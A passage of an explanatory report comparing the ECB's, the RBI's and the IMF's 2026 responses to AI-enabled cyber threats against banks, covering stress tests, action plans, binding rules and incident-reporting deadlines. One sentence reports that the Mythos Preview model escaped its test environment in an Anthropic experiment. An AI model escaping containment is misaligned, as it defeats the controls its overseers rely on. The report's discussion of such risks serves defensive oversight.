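But DORA gives banks no right to use a restricted model. The ECB can give orders to banks but not to Anthropic, so in May all it could do about access was tell banks to manage without the model. DORA also doesn't provide specialists or make unpaid open-source maintainers write fixes sooner.

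Access has become less of a problem since Elderson's interview, because Anthropic has opened its restricted models to more organisations and some models on general sale are now more capable than Mythos Preview was. His advice to use existing AI tools is therefore better in December than it was in May. Europe still depends on foreign companies for those tools, as the US export controls in June showed. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience* reports that Elderson has also warned about Europe's reliance on outside providers of technology, energy and financial services.

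The legal force of the individual measures is less clear. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations". But Buch offered the specific actions only "for consideration", so a bank could presumably protect its payment system differently as long as it complied with DORA. Banks had already complained to the ECB about similar ambiguity, and Elderson acknowledged in his May interview that they sometimes experience its guides as binding in practice, although legally they are not. A bank may well expect to be penalised for rejecting a suggestion from the supervisor that sets its capital requirement.

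### The 2024 stress test

The ECB already had some evidence on how well these banks would recover, because it put 109 of them through a cyber stress test in 2024. In the scenario, all of a bank's preventive defences fail and an attack damages the databases of its core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire about how it would respond. For 28 of them, the test also required a real recovery of their systems, and supervisors visited to check it.

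The ECB said in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Among other things, it wanted banks to meet their own targets for recovery time, assess how much they depended on important technology suppliers, and estimate what an attack would cost them.

This test has stayed more relevant than most evidence from before Mythos because it starts after the attacker has succeeded. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or a model broke in. A bank that needed four days to rebuild its database in 2024 would need about four days after an AI-assisted attack, unless it has improved since.

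But the general finding rests largely on banks' written accounts of themselves, because 81 of the 109 did not have to show that their recovery worked. The test also assessed each bank separately, so it couldn't show what would happen to the others while one was rebuilding. Some of the problems it found were evidently still unsolved two years later, because Buch told banks in her letter to deal with open findings from the test "without delay".

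### Since the October deadline

On November 9, the ECB told the euro area's finance ministers in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that it was assessing banks' action plans. It intends to identify where banks need to improve and to share good practices with the industry. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reported in early December that the review was continuing. Outsiders will probably never see the individual plans, because publishing them would help attackers.

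The ECB's annual review of banks, whose results came out in November, found deficiencies in cybersecurity and other technology at 92 percent of banks, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). If the review covered all 110 banks, about 101 had at least one deficiency.

The poor scores are more worrying than the 92 percent figure, because they reflect how serious the problems are. A deficiency can be small, and a thorough inspector will find one at almost any large company. The review can't show whether the action plans work, because banks had only just submitted them, so next year's scores will be a better test.

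On November 19, the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027 and that it would prioritise banks' financial and operational resilience. It seems right not to respond to this risk with a large across-the-board increase in capital requirements, since extra capital can't restore lost records.

### India's advisory

India's government and central bank acted within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In late April, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the technology minister met the country's commercial banks to discuss how criminals could exploit software flaws. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026).

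The RBI sent its advisory to commercial banks on April 27 and a companion version to non-bank payment operators on June 1. *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, goes through the advisory to banks clause by clause. Six clauses deal with defending a bank against AI-assisted attacks, and 13 deal with the bank's own use of AI.

Much of the first part resembles what the ECB asked for ten weeks later. Banks should check every request, patch exposed systems faster, rehearse their response and assume that an attacker will get in. The RBI also wants each bank to keep a list of the components inside its software. When someone discloses a flaw in widely used open-source code, the bank can then look up which of its programs contain that code, instead of searching them all or asking every supplier, which can take days. If a bank delays fixing a flaw, it has to record the decision,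 get it approved and keep track of it, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

The second part covers the dangers of a bank's own AI, which the ECB's letter barely covers. The RBI wants banks to treat an AI agent that can act on their systems like a powerful employee account. Banks would give the agent only the access its job requires, have a person approve risky steps, and log everything the agent does. This is a reasonable precaution given that Mythos Preview escaped its test environment in one of Anthropic's experiments.

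Indian banks and payment operators had to compare their defences with the advisory, get board approval for the result, and submit it with a dated plan by June 30, according to the newsletter All About Fintech (2026). If that deadline applied to both versions of the advisory, banks had 64 days and payment operators had 29. The ECB gave its banks 116 days. A month is enough to list the obvious gaps but hardly enough to examine every supplier, so some of the Indian assessments were probably rushed.

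All About Fintech also argues that many institutions are misreading the advisory. It says the RBI expects them to test their defences with AI, which a bank can't do if it keeps AI away from its systems entirely. KPMG's summary lists simulated attacks and drills without specifying that AI must carry them out, so this may be a strict reading. Either way, testing with AI is difficult because the RBI wants banks to prevent sensitive data from leaking through outside AI tools, and a model can't search a bank's code for flaws without access to it. Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats* reports that firms are examining whether advanced AI could expose their internal designs.

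A bank could avoid sending its code abroad by running a downloadable model on its own computers. That model would probably be weaker than the best restricted ones, and the bank would have to pay for the hardware and staff to run it. The advisory does not settle which of these risks a bank should prefer, and a small bank may have trouble judging this alone.

### Binding rules, with some banks left out

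According to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns*, the RBI met banks to learn how they protected their AI systems and the outside models they used. Bank executives said the aim was to judge preparedness, not to issue immediate orders.

The RBI issued firmer rules on July 31, a set of binding Directions for commercial banks called the *Cybersecurity, Technology: Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework* (2026). They cover cybersecurity in general, starting with the duties of a bank's board. According to the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, banks must report a cyber incident within six hours of detecting it, and their contracts with suppliers must let the RBI audit those suppliers. The companies that connect cash machines to banks must also meet minimum standards. DSCI points out that attackers have long exploited this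 kind of outsourced equipment.

It expects the six-hour limit to force many banks to replace manual reporting with automatic systems. A short deadline gets a warning to other banks sooner, but the early reports will contain more mistakes, because after six hours a bank may not know whether it is dealing with an attack or a broken server.

The Directions leave out small finance banks, which mainly serve poorer customers and small businesses, and payments banks, which take deposits but don't lend. The consultancy Ogma (2026) says older instructions still apply to them and expects the RBI to extend the new rules to smaller banks later. The April advisory covers both groups. Small banks would find the new rules the hardest to afford, but it is odd to leave them for later when cheap AI-assisted attacks make them more attractive targets than they used to be.

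### "Fully prepared"?

At its monetary policy meeting in early June, the RBI said it remained "fully prepared" for cyber threats from advanced AI, Outlook Business reports. On June 30 it published a survey of the financial system's preparedness, in which AI-enabled attacks ranked as the most important near-term cyber threat. Telangana Today's *AI-enabled cyber attacks biggest near-term challenge for banks, says RBI* (2026) reports that institutions did well at scanning their important systems for flaws and testing them with simulated break-ins, but needed to improve staff awareness, incident response and their ability to collect evidence after an attack.

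The two statements can both be true, since a central bank can be ready while some of the banks it supervises are not. But the weaknesses are in the areas that matter most once an attacker is inside a bank's systems. If a bank can't reconstruct what an intruder did, it doesn't know which records to trust and can't safely restart.

The survey measures what institutions are worried about, not how many attacks have occurred. Respondents answered after two months of official warnings about Mythos, which would have led them to rank AI near the top. *RBI Flags AI-Enabled Cyberattacks as Top Threat to Indian Banking Sector* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise calls this a perceived risk and notes that no attack was reported. The respondents' concern has looked more justified since November, when CERT-In warned of AI-assisted attacks that caused unauthorised payments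 at Indian firms.

### How the two compare with the IMF's advice

| | ECB | RBI | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | A letter backed by DORA, which is binding | An advisory, then binding Directions for larger commercial banks | None |
| Time to submit a plan | 116 days | 64 days for banks, 29 for payment operators | No deadline |
| First report of an incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | Within 6 hours of detecting it | Promptly |
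| Suppliers | Banks check that suppliers can patch quickly, and EU authorities oversee critical ones | Banks assess suppliers' risks, and contracts allow RBI audits | Supervisors look for dependencies that many firms share |
| Access to restricted models | None provided | None provided | None provided, but a warning that access is unequal |

The RBI was faster, and its advice on banks' own AI is more complete. The ECB gave banks longer to prepare a broader plan and postponed other work to free up time for it. It told banks to start on urgent fixes before they submitted anything, but a bank that waited until its plan was finished lost almost four months, from July 7 to October 31. In that period, Moonshot released two stronger models, and an attacker with AI tools broke into banks in South Korea.

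The ECB, the RBI and the IMF largely agree on how a single bank should defend itself. The IMF also wants authorities to simulate an outage together with its effects on other banks and markets. Neither the ECB's letter nor the RBI's advisory, as KPMG summarises it, calls for such a test. Both mainly cover each institution's own defences, suppliers and recovery.

The ECB could partly close that gap by using the action plans, which it has promised to compare for trends and common difficulties. The comparison could also show whether many banks' emergency plans rely on the same cloud company.
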